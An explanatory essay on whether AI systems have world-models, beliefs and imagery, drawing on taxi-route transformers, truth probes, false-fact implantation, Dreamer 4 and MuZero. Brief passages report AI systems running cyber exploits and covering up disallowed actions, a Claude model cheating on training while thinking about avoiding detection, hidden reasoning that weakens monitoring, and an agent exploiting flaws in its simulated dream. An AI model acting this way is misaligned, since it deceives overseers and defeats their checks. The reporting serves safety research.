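They tested the idea on taxi directions in Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. Between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid, and 97% of the first network's were the shortest possible.

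| Measure | Shortest routes | Altered lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Treats histories with the same end state alike (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Finds the continuations that tell different states apart (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |

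Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map implied by the third network's routes. It contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors could not explain this, because adding them to real routes at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

These results matter for the search for inner maps because a probe could find the current intersection even in networks that treated equivalent histories very differently. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random legal games, whose inner map survived the earlier tests, did well on both new measures, while a version trained on championship games did badly.

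The measures depend on a threshold, because a network gives almost every continuation some probability. Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as possible if the network gave each step a probability above 1%, and tried other rules too. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) avoids such thresholds by testing models with adversarial sequences. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper for economists, cites the taxi result and a similar one on planetary orbits. It warns researchers not to assume that a language model's mistakes are just noise around an accurate world-model.

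This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. The taxi networks were competent at a narrow task, and two of them failed when they had to continue from unusual places. The network that coped best with detours was also the one that had recovered most of the street map. We would expect this pattern if broad competence requires a world-model and narrow competence does not.

### Is recoverable information represented?

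If we can recover the drawer's 70% from a robot's choices, the robot may represent that probability, or we may just have worked it out ourselves. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a world-model. They don't claim that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claims about what the agent "knows".

There is a good case that the robot represents the probability. Unlike a trained probe, the recovery procedure contains no information about the flat and is the same for every agent, so the probability can only have come from the robot's policy. The probability also affects what the robot does. If the drawer opened on only 30% of pulls, a competent robot would have to switch lamps at a different point.

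The main objection is that a lookup table could pass the same test. A table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would meet all the theorem's conditions, and we could recover the transition probabilities from it. But it would only store answers, like the table of tic-tac-toe positions, and no entry in it would represent how often the drawer opens.

A common reply is that no real system could hold such a table. The LessWrong post *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* grants that an infinite table could imitate an agent perfectly, but notes that actual models have limited memory. Cifuentes shows that the number of goals with two alternatives grows exponentially with their depth. For 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of 10, his formula gives on the order of 2<sup>2000</sup> goals, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An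 agent that handles all these goals must work out its answers from something much smaller than a table.

This reply is convincing for general agents, but it assumes a limit on memory that the theorem doesn't include. It also doesn't help if we only know how the agent answers the test questions. A robot could pass the ten-pull test by storing just eleven entries, "red" for k from 0 to 6 and "green" for k from 7 to 10, and know nothing else about the drawer.

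So recovering a probability from an agent's choices does not by itself show that the agent represents it. The evidence is much stronger if the agent also succeeds at a huge range of other goals with limited memory, because the simplest way to do that is to use one estimate for many purposes. We could look for such an estimate by editing the robot's activations. If changing a single inner state made the robot switch lamps at a different point and also try the coat before the drawer, that state would be a good candidate for its estimate of how often the drawer opens.

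A further difficulty is that representations can be wrong. The theorem recovers the true probabilities by assuming that the agent is competent. Richens and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent only has to do well by the standards of its own model. If the robot wrongly estimated that the drawer opens half the time, it would switch at k = 5, and we would recover its estimate of 0.5. However, this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be used to prove that the agent has one. Without some such assumption, we can't tell a false model from bad planning. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, we can always construct a false model of the world under which the same behaviour would count as good.

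### What behaviour doesn't reveal

Even if we know that an agent has a world-model and acts on it, its past behaviour may not tell us what it will do when conditions change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It correctly predicts how each treatment affects patients' health and how often good health goes with a certain blood pressure reading. Conditions change when patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that reading.

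Bellot and colleagues describe two models the AI might have. Both fit everything it has seen, but they imply different success rates once blood pressure is fixed:

| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First possible model | 20% | 80% |
| Second possible model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would switch everyone to the second treatment, and an AI with the second model would do the opposite. We could not tell from their earlier behaviour which one we had.

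Sometimes we can rule out some decisions, especially if the new condition was already common in the data. But Bellot and colleagues prove that we can't rule out any decision if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what. They also show that we can't tell from an AI's behaviour whether it considers its decisions fair, meaning that it expects the outcome would have been the same if a patient had belonged to a different group. But we can use its behaviour to put limits on how much harm it expects its decisions to cause.

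This is compatible with recovering a world-model from behaviour, because transition probabilities leave out some facts about causes. Suppose the robot has learned that the coat and the key are always in the same room. The key may be in the coat pocket, or the owner may drop both in the same place on coming home. The two explanations can give the same transition probabilities, so the robot could do equally well at its usual goals with either. The difference matters only if a guest moves the coat to another room and the robot has to decide whether the key has gone with it.

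## Belief: what the system takes to be so

A robot's network can encode "the key is in the drawer" without the robot believing it. Suppose the robot's owner asks whether the key is in the drawer, or a guest says it is and the owner replies that the guest is wrong. The robot has to process that content to follow either conversation, and a probe could probably find it in the network's activations, but neither conversation gives the robot a good reason to go to the drawer. If the robot believes the key is there, it relies on this content in many tasks. It goes to the drawer to fetch the key, tells a visitor to look there, and speaks up if someone is about to give away the desk that contains the drawer.

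Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, use animal tracks to illustrate the difference between carrying information and believing it. A person can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow only carries the information and has no beliefs about wildlife. Likewise, a researcher who reads a fact off a language model's activations may be learning something the model does not believe.

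### Belief as a probability distribution

A robot that is unsure where the key is can still have credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Suppose its credence is 0.7 that the key is in the drawer and 0.3 that it is in the coat. The robot searches the drawer and finds nothing, though if the key were there, it would find it nine times in ten. Under Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies each credence by the chance of finding nothing if the key were in that place, then divides each result by their total so that the new credences add up to 1.

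| Place | Credence before | Chance of finding nothing | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.37 ≈ 0.19 |
| Coat | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.37 ≈ 0.81 |

The robot should now go to the hall. A second failed search of the drawer would lower its credence that the key is there to about 0.02, assuming each search misses the key independently of the other. If the key has slipped behind the lining, the robot learns very little by searching again in the same way.

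The quality of the search matters as much as its result. If the search would find a key in the drawer only half the time, the credence for the drawer would fall only to 0.54, and the drawer would still be more likely than the coat. The coat becomes more likely only if the search would have found the key more than 57% of the time. So to update properly, the robot needs a generative model as well as its two credences.

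*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found such distributions inside transformers. Its experiments used sequences of symbols from an artificial process with hidden states. An ideal predictor of these sequences would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol. With three hidden states, we can draw each possible distribution as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. (If the key could also be in a bag, the robot's credences would be a point in a triangle with corners for the drawer, the coat and the bag.) Each symbol moves the points in its own way, and applying these moves in every possible order produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

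The researchers recorded activations from the residual stream, the running set of numbers to which each layer of a transformer adds its results. They looked for a linear readout of the ideal predictor's credences in these activations. The readout gave a two-dimensional picture that closely matched the predicted fractal, more so in networks that predicted the symbols better.

The networks had learned only to predict the next symbol, so this is good evidence that prediction can lead a network to encode uncertainty about hidden causes. But the researchers knew the process exactly and could calculate the right credences for comparison. Nobody can do that for a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Hofweber and colleagues instead propose assigning credences to language models based on the probabilities the models give to possible next words.

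### Four requirements for a belief-like state

Bets can reveal a person's credences, much as the choice of lamp revealed the robot's estimate of how often the drawer opens. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that this method works badly for language models because they can't receive winnings and might not care about them. Researchers can, however, read and edit all of a model's activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for an internal representation of truth. This is a state that marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence, and helps determine the output. They propose four requirements for such a state, which it can meet to varying degrees.

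Accuracy requires the marks to be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. We attribute beliefs to a model to explain its success, and false beliefs would rarely explain it. A model trained on false documents might still have beliefs that are false but entirely reasonable. Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring reasonableness instead of accuracy, but reject the idea because reasonableness is much harder to test. They compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts with simple matters such as whether it is raining, rather than monetary policy, and can discover the speaker's mistakes later.

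A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that it detects truth, because on any practical set of test sentences, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being accepted by scientists or being both true and easy to check online. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that classified true and false statements well, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

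Those probes failed the coherence requirement. A model that marks "the key is in the drawer" as true should mark "the key is not in the drawer" as false, and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change its mark. The marks should also extend to combinations of sentences, and credences should obey the laws of probability. Researchers can test coherence even where they don't know the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should give "even" and "odd" credences that add up to 1. But coherence alone is also too weak a requirement, because a probe could meet it by tracking what most Westerners believe, which could be about as coherent as the truth.

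Uniformity requires that one method of reading a model's beliefs work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently for every subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not use a method developed on familiar subjects to discover what it believes about new ones.

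The last requirement, use, is that the model relies on the marks to decide what to output. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. Suppose researchers edit its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" moves towards "false". If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence it was using the mark. Use is hard to test in general, because the effect of a belief depends on what else the system is trying to do. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from knowing where the key is, but they would tell a visitor different things.

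A state could meet the first three requirements but fail the fourth. Suppose the robot's network marks sentences about the flat as true or false. The marks are nearly always right, they reverse when someone adds "not", and the same readout works for keys, lamps and coats. But the robot moves by a fixed routine, checking the drawer, then the coat, then the shelf, and it answers every question about the key with "Let me look." If an engineer reverses the mark for "the key is in the drawer", the robot's behaviour doesn't change. The engineer could learn a lot about the flat from these marks, but they are not the robot's beliefs, because the robot doesn't use them.

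### Accounts that need no inner state

Many philosophers define belief by dispositions instead of looking for marks. On this dispositional account, to believe that the key is in the drawer is to be disposed to act and speak accordingly, whatever happens inside. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang et al., 2024) applies this approach to language models. It draws on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whose behavioural criterion is that a model believes something if, when asked directly, it consistently says so or says things that fit with it. Schwitzgebel calls this state "belief*" because it doesn't imply conscious experience.

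Ward and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral on linked questions. A model that agreed that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird counted as coherent if it also agreed that blackbirds have wings. The models varied in accuracy and coherence, and size explained only some of the variation. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that answers to questions are limited evidence of belief. For example, the owner might instruct the robot to tell all visitors that the key is in the drawer, while the robot itself always fetches it from the coat. If we only asked the robot questions, we would attribute the wrong belief to it. This example is a problem for the question-and-answer test but not for the dispositional account, which also counts the robot's disposition to walk to the coat.

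According to interpretationism, whether a system has beliefs depends on how well attributing them explains its behaviour. On Daniel Dennett's version, we take the "intentional stance" towards a system when we predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. If this works well for a wide range of behaviour, the system is by definition an intentional system. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, notes that many people will think this makes agency depend too much on the interpreter. The worry is only partly justified. Although observers choose whether to attribute beliefs to the robot, its behaviour determines whether their predictions are right. If the robot heads for the hall whenever someone needs the key, an observer who attributes to it the belief that the key is in the drawer will keep making wrong predictions.

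Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief require no inner representation, but they have practical reasons for looking inside language models. They argued in 2024 that such models did no long-term planning and that their behaviour offered little evidence about their beliefs. Behaviour now offers interpreters much more evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions AI systems that carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. But Lindsey also reports growing concern that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make behavioural evidence less complete and strengthen the case for looking inside.

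Hofweber and colleagues argue that an inner state might not be a belief even if it represents the world correctly. A person who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant makes a mistake by believing they are, but not by imagining it. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false.

They then ask what standard applies to the states inside a language model. Training on text alone adjusts those states to predict the next word. If a simple but false model of the world predicted the text better than a true one, its falsity would not be a defect. On this argument, a language model trained only on text has no beliefs, even if it contains an accurate world-model. Further training can make truth a standard for those states if people rate the model's answers partly for truthfulness and training adjusts the states to earn better ratings.

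One difficulty is that human ratings reward answers that raters think are true, whether or not they are. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the same kind of training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. The argument may also exclude too much, since natural selection shaped human brains for reproduction and people still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein use this comparison against a related argument, that a system trained to predict words can't really know anything. The comparison shows that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. Hofweber and colleagues already grant that, and deny only that it makes truth the system's standard. But if the original goal always fixed the standard, human beliefs would be defective when they failed to help reproduction, not when they were false. A defender of the argument would have to explain how human beliefs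 came to have truth as their standard, and that explanation might also apply to some models trained only on text.

For an engineer repairing a robot, these disputes matter less than they seem to. The accounts mostly agree on whether a robot has a belief when it goes to the drawer, sends visitors there and changes its plans if someone edits the corresponding inner state. They differ on cases such as a model that answers well but has no single state that marks truth. Experiments on language models suggest that such cases may be common.

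### Truth directions and where they fail

A truth direction is a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. To find one, researchers run simple labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" through a network. They record the activations at the final token, where the network can have gathered information from the whole statement, and train a linear probe on them. In Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the probe gives the probability that a statement is true as

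p = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the list of activations, μ is their average over the training statements, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The list of weights, w, is the truth direction.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

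*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used an untrained network as a control, as the Othello-GPT experiments did. Four types of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals when Llama-3.1-8B had random weights, and all four scored 1 when it had its trained weights.

They also returned to the problem of negation, which they attribute to the models rather than the probes. For each of six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the most capable model they tested. However, they set a low bar for success, counting any score above 0.5.

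Poulis and colleagues found that the answer also depends on which layer is probed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on these from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probe scored about 0 between layers 4 and 10. It classified nearly every true statement as false and nearly every false one as true. We would expect this if the probe registered only whether the city and the country go together, and ignored the word "not". By the middle layers, the probe worked on both kinds of statement. Bao and colleagues had examined only one layer in each model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, about where Poulis and colleagues saw the early and later patterns in balance. Some of the failures that Bao and colleagues attributed to the models being weaker may therefore reflect the choice of layer.

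Truth directions transfer surprisingly well in some cases. Probes that Bao and colleagues trained on plain statements also worked on "and" and "or" sentences, multiple-choice questions and trivia. When they used one to filter Llama-3.1-8B's trivia answers, it accepted 80% of them, and the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%. But the directions become less reliable when the model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues tested this with counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list, and with arithmetic:

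| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with one operation | Simple facts about cities | 0.96 |
| Counting in a list of two cities | Counting in a list of five | 0.57 |
| Counting in a list of five | Counting in a list of five | 0.82 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | Below 0.65 |

The failures have two possible explanations. The model may not have computed the answer by the end of the sentence, in which case it has no belief for a probe to detect. A person who has just read a list of five cities may not have a belief about the count either. Alternatively, the model may have an answer but encode it along a different direction. The results for the list of five support the second explanation at least in part, since a probe trained on those statements detected a signal that the other probe missed.

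Wording also affects probes for truth. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the statements alone. Yet the question also made some probes transfer better between tasks. In reviewing other work, they report that Schouten and colleagues found in 2025 that adding a premise could change how a probe classified the statement after it, and that Ying and colleagues found in 2026 that transfer depends on whether a statement is true empirically, logically or in fiction. The fictional case matters for reading a model's beliefs while it plays a role.

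The evidence that models meet Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement is strong for simple facts, and coherence under negation is better in larger models and later layers. Uniformity has the weakest support, and it also bears on whether a model has one world-model or many. Bao and colleagues did not test for use, meaning whether models rely on truth directions, but they cite experiments in which Marks and Tegmark edited activations along such directions and found strong effects on the output. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion weights, and only for linear directions at the final token, so larger models may represent truth more uniformly, or in a way that is harder to detect.

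Newer tools translate a model's activations into text. Anthropic built one such tool, *natural language autoencoders*, by training its model Claude to explain its own activations. When one Claude model cheated on a training task, the explanations mentioned avoiding detection. According to Lindsey, by December 2026 Anthropic was using monitors based on such tools every day, but the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A translation that mentioned a key in a drawer would also not show whether the model believed the key was there or was only considering the possibility.

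### How deeply models believe implanted facts

Another way to study belief is to try to create one. If engineers trained the robot on documents saying that keys in this flat always hang in the hall, it might merely repeat the sentence, or it might also plan its routes accordingly and defend the claim when a guest disagreed. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, call this difference belief depth. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The facts fell into four classes:

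| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

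They compared three methods. The simplest was a prompt asserting the fact. Another model wrote 20 persuasive versions of this prompt, and they chose the most effective. The second method, AlphaEdit, selectively changes the weights that link a subject to a fact. For the third, synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 varied, generated documents in which the fact was true, such as news articles and textbooks, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

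Slocum and colleagues measured generality with tasks that involved the implanted fact only indirectly. A model implanted with the belief that cakes normally bake at 450 °F, not 350 °F, had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models generally applied the false fact in these tasks after prompting or document training, though less so for egregious falsehoods. AlphaEdit did poorly, often implanting one consequence of a fact without the rest.

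The other two methods, prompting and training on documents, gave different results when the models were challenged. The researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked them to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Models that had the fact only from a prompt often abandoned it. Models trained on documents usually kept it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning also made little difference. In Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length, the implanted beliefs survived up to 1,200 tokens of critical reflection. In one case it noted that 350 °F was common advice for cakes but still settled on 450 °F.

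These results exclude ambiguous answers and rely on another language model's judgment of which fact each answer supported. The false facts about recent events were also easy to implant, because they reversed surprising real events and even the original model often found them plausible.

The internal measurements show why a truth direction can't establish what a model believes. An ordinary truth probe classified most implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the researchers had used a prompt or documents. Yet the prompted models abandoned the implanted facts under pressure. The probe seems to have detected what the model was treating as true in that conversation, which is weaker than belief.

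Slocum and colleagues then designed a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. When the falsehoods had been implanted through document training, the probes missed all those about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. But even if a probe can tell an implanted fact from a genuine one, that does not prove that the model disbelieves the implanted fact. One of the probes relied partly on features related to how normal a text seemed, and the generated documents contained unusually many words for surprise. It also relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have represented some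 implanted facts more like suppositions.

The model's behaviour was most divided on the inverse cube law. After document training, it used this false law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. On a dispositional account, the model has some of a believer's dispositions and lacks others, and there may be no further fact about what it really believes. Someone who thinks of belief as an inner mark could look for two marks, one that the model uses to calculate and another that it uses to judge what people write.

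## Imagery: generating what is not being perceived

When the household robot pictures the drawer open while its camera shows it closed, the picture is imagery because it has the form of perception but does not come from present input. As in perception, the drawer appears from some angle, with the key nearer one side than the other.

Imagery does not depend on belief, since a robot can picture things as it believes they are or as it believes they are not. Imagery also differs from supposition. A robot can suppose that a key is nowhere in the flat and conclude that it should ring the owner, but no image can show that the key is nowhere in the flat, since an image of an empty drawer shows only an empty drawer. Descartes made a related point about the chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides. He could reason about it, but his mental picture of it would have fitted other many-sided figures equally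 well.

The phrase "the form of perception" is harder to apply to a machine. A robot's perception starts with an array of pixels, but its network compresses them into a latent state, and the rest of the system works from that. If the form of its perception is the pixels, only machines that generate pictures have imagery, but many more machines have it if the form is the latent state.

### One model, with or without input

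Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee, in *Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)*, attribute perception and imagination to a single generative model, which perceives when it is coupled to sense data and imagines when it is decoupled from them. They propose this as part of a theory of consciousness, but engineers have built machines that work this way, and we can describe them without the theory.

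Oh divides such a machine into four parts. *x* is an image, *z* is a latent state, *a* is an action, and *h* is a running memory. A hat marks a prediction, and ~ means that the machine draws a value at random from a probability distribution.

- The memory update, h<sub>t</sub> = H(h<sub>t−1</sub>, z<sub>t−1</sub>, a<sub>t−1</sub>), adds the latest state and action to the memory.
- The encoder, z<sub>t</sub> ~ q(z<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>), infers the latent state from the memory and the current image.
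- The dynamics model, ẑ<sub>t</sub> ~ p(ẑ<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>), predicts the latent state from the memory alone.
- The decoder, x̂<sub>t</sub> ~ p(x̂<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>, z<sub>t</sub>), turns a latent state back into an image.

While the robot watches the drawer, the encoder corrects the robot's latent state with every new frame. To imagine pulling the handle, the robot encodes one last frame, adds the pull to its memory, and uses the dynamics model instead of the encoder to produce the next state. It then chooses another action, adds that to its memory, and predicts the state that follows. The resulting sequence of states is called a rollout. Because the predictions are random draws, the drawer may slide open in one rollout and stick in the next. The robot can decode any of these states into a picture, but it doesn't need pictures to continue the rollout.

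### Learning from imagined experience

Rollouts let an agent practise without acting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to a 1990 design by Schmidhuber, and credits Ha and Schmidhuber with first making it work at scale on pixel inputs. They trained an agent inside a "dream" to dodge fireballs in a simple shooting game. For this game, their dynamics model also predicted whether the agent would die. During practice the agent received latent states directly, so it learned to dodge fireballs without receiving images of them.

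The dream was wrong in ways that the agent could exploit. In early experiments it found a way of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing, and even made fireballs vanish as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber countered this by making the dream more random, using a setting called temperature. Scores are the average number of time steps the agent survived, up to a maximum of 2,100:

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the actual game |
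|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the actual game. At the lowest temperature, the imagined monsters never fired, so the agent had nothing to learn from. Raising the temperature made the dream harder and noisier, which left the agent fewer errors to exploit, though too much noise made learning difficult. Even the best dream could not track the number of monsters. Imagery can therefore be useful without being fully accurate, but an agent that optimises against its own imagery will tend to find the errors in it.

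Later systems imagine far more complicated scenes. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced Dreamer 4, an agent with 2 billion weights that plays Minecraft, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). They first used 2,541 hours of recorded play to train an encoder and decoder to compress video, and a dynamics model to predict the compressed frames. They then added outputs that imitated the players' actions and predicted rewards. Finally, the agent practised in imagined rollouts that began at moments from the recordings. The reward output scored each rollout, and the training algorithm changed the agent's policy while leaving the main network fixed.

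The agent never played the game during training. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model, which learned from the same recordings by imitation alone, made the pickaxe in 11% of games. Finding a diamond takes experienced people about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had done it after learning only from recordings.

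To test the imagery itself, Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside their model, Dreamer 4. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model they tested. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, large structures appeared that nobody had built. Oasis seems to have generated a typical continuation of the scene instead of one that followed from the player's actions. Dreamer 4 is more accurate, but it works from only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change.

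Dreamer 4 learns most of what it can imagine by watching video. When Hafner and colleagues kept the record of players' actions for only 100 hours of its training video, the model still predicted the effects of actions with 85% of the fully trained model's score on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. It could also predict the effects of actions in two regions of the game that it had seen only in video without action records. A robot might similarly learn what a drawer looks like as it opens from videos of kitchens, and then need only a little practice to connect this to the movements of its own gripper.

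Google DeepMind's Genie 4 generates explorable scenes with sound, and users can change the weather or add characters by typing. Rivas and Kumar's *Genie 4 is now available* (2026) announced its release to subscribers on 18 November 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, it supports around a minute of continuous interaction, and objects and visual details can drift, especially in longer sessions or as the user moves around. In an early robotics experiment, another model writes a step-by-step plan and passes it to Genie 4 as captions while the scene is being generated.

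To count as imagery, a picture has to represent something for the system that produces it, for instance by shaping what the system does or predicts next. A printer produces pictures, but they represent nothing to the printer. Generated frames can meet this requirement when a model uses them to predict later frames, as in the "dreaming" experiments of *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026). If an imagined drawer slides open in one frame, the model uses that frame to predict what is inside. Errors in one frame can also carry into later ones. In one of the paper's comparisons, a longer memory helped only the agents whose memory held true frames.

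### Planners that draw nothing

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans by looking ahead but has no decoder. It encodes the current position into a hidden state, then predicts how possible moves would change that state. It is trained to predict only the immediate reward, the eventual outcome and the move that a search would recommend. The hidden state doesn't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the board. MuZero still played chess, shogi and Go as well as AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules of those games built in.

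If the robot planned this way, its hidden state might encode that pulling the handle is promising without encoding the drawer's colour or even that it is a drawer. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found this kind of organisation in a task where a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. Two situations with nearly the same position and speed can have very different prospects. MuZero's hidden states grouped situations by how easily one leads to another, so some such pairs ended up far apart.

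Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained versions of MuZero with an added decoder to see what the hidden states contained. In Go, the decoded boards were accurate for familiar positions and stayed fairly clear for a few imagined moves, but had blurred by the 20th. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the decoded picture often had no ball. The agent still played about as well as one without a decoder, with average scores of 359 and 383 respectively.

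These pictures are weak evidence about ordinary MuZero, because training with a decoder pushes the hidden states to keep visual detail. A missing ball also doesn't prove that the agent had lost track of it, since leaving out a few pixels barely increases a decoder's reconstruction error. The experiment does show that MuZero can plan well with hidden states that decode into poor pictures.

The joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is a different case. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has championed this design, in which an encoder turns each observation into a list of features, called an embedding, and a predictor estimates the next embedding. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) writes a rollout as

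ê<sub>k+i</sub> = P(ê<sub>k+i−1</sub>, g(a<sub>k+i−1</sub>))

where ê is a predicted embedding, P the predictor, and g(a) an encoded action. The robot would encode an image of its goal, such as the key in its gripper, and look for actions whose predicted result came close to it. During training, the algorithm compares each prediction with the encoder's own embedding of what actually happened next. The encoder could make this trivially easy by giving every image the same embedding, so training needs an extra term that keeps embeddings spread out.

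The main advantage of planning without generating pixels is efficiency. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that a robot planner based on V-JEPA 2, a JEPA trained on video, takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a planner that generates pixels. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small JEPA that plans up to 48 times faster than world-models built on large pretrained networks, and probes could read physical quantities from its embeddings. Yunzhu Li of Columbia University told Live Science that people don't imagine the exact value of every pixel either, but that engineers find it easier to debug a model whose predictions they can see.

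Neither kind of planner produces pixels, but imagery doesn't require them, since people have imagery and their brains contain no pixels. A better test is whether a system's imagined states have the same form as the states it has when it perceives. V-JEPA 2 passes this test. Its developers trained a separate decoder on embeddings of frames the encoder had seen, then applied it unchanged to predicted embeddings. In the resulting images, shown in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the important parts of the scene are recognisable, but the backgrounds are blurry, partly because the decoder was simple. The decoder worked on the predictions because they had the same form as the system's perceptions.

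The case for imagery is weaker in MuZero. Its original training never compares an imagined state with the state the encoder later produces, and Guei and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two often diverged. MuZero predicts what would follow from a move, so it has hypotheticals, but it may have no imagery of them.

### Pictures or descriptions

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether human imagery is picture-like. In a depictive, or picture-like, format, parts of the representation stand for parts of the object, and distances in the representation correspond to distances in the scene. A descriptive format works more like the sentence "the key is at the front of the drawer", which states where the key is without arranging its words to match the drawer's layout.

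Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler (1971) showed people pairs of drawings of objects made of cubes and asked whether the two objects had the same shape. Their response time rose linearly with the angle between the objects, by about one second for every 60 degrees, as if they were turning one object in their minds. Turning an object in depth took no longer than turning it in the plane of the page, so people were apparently rotating something more like a solid object than a flat picture. Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues (1978) had people memorise a map of an island and found that they took longer to shift their attention across it from memory when the distance was longer.

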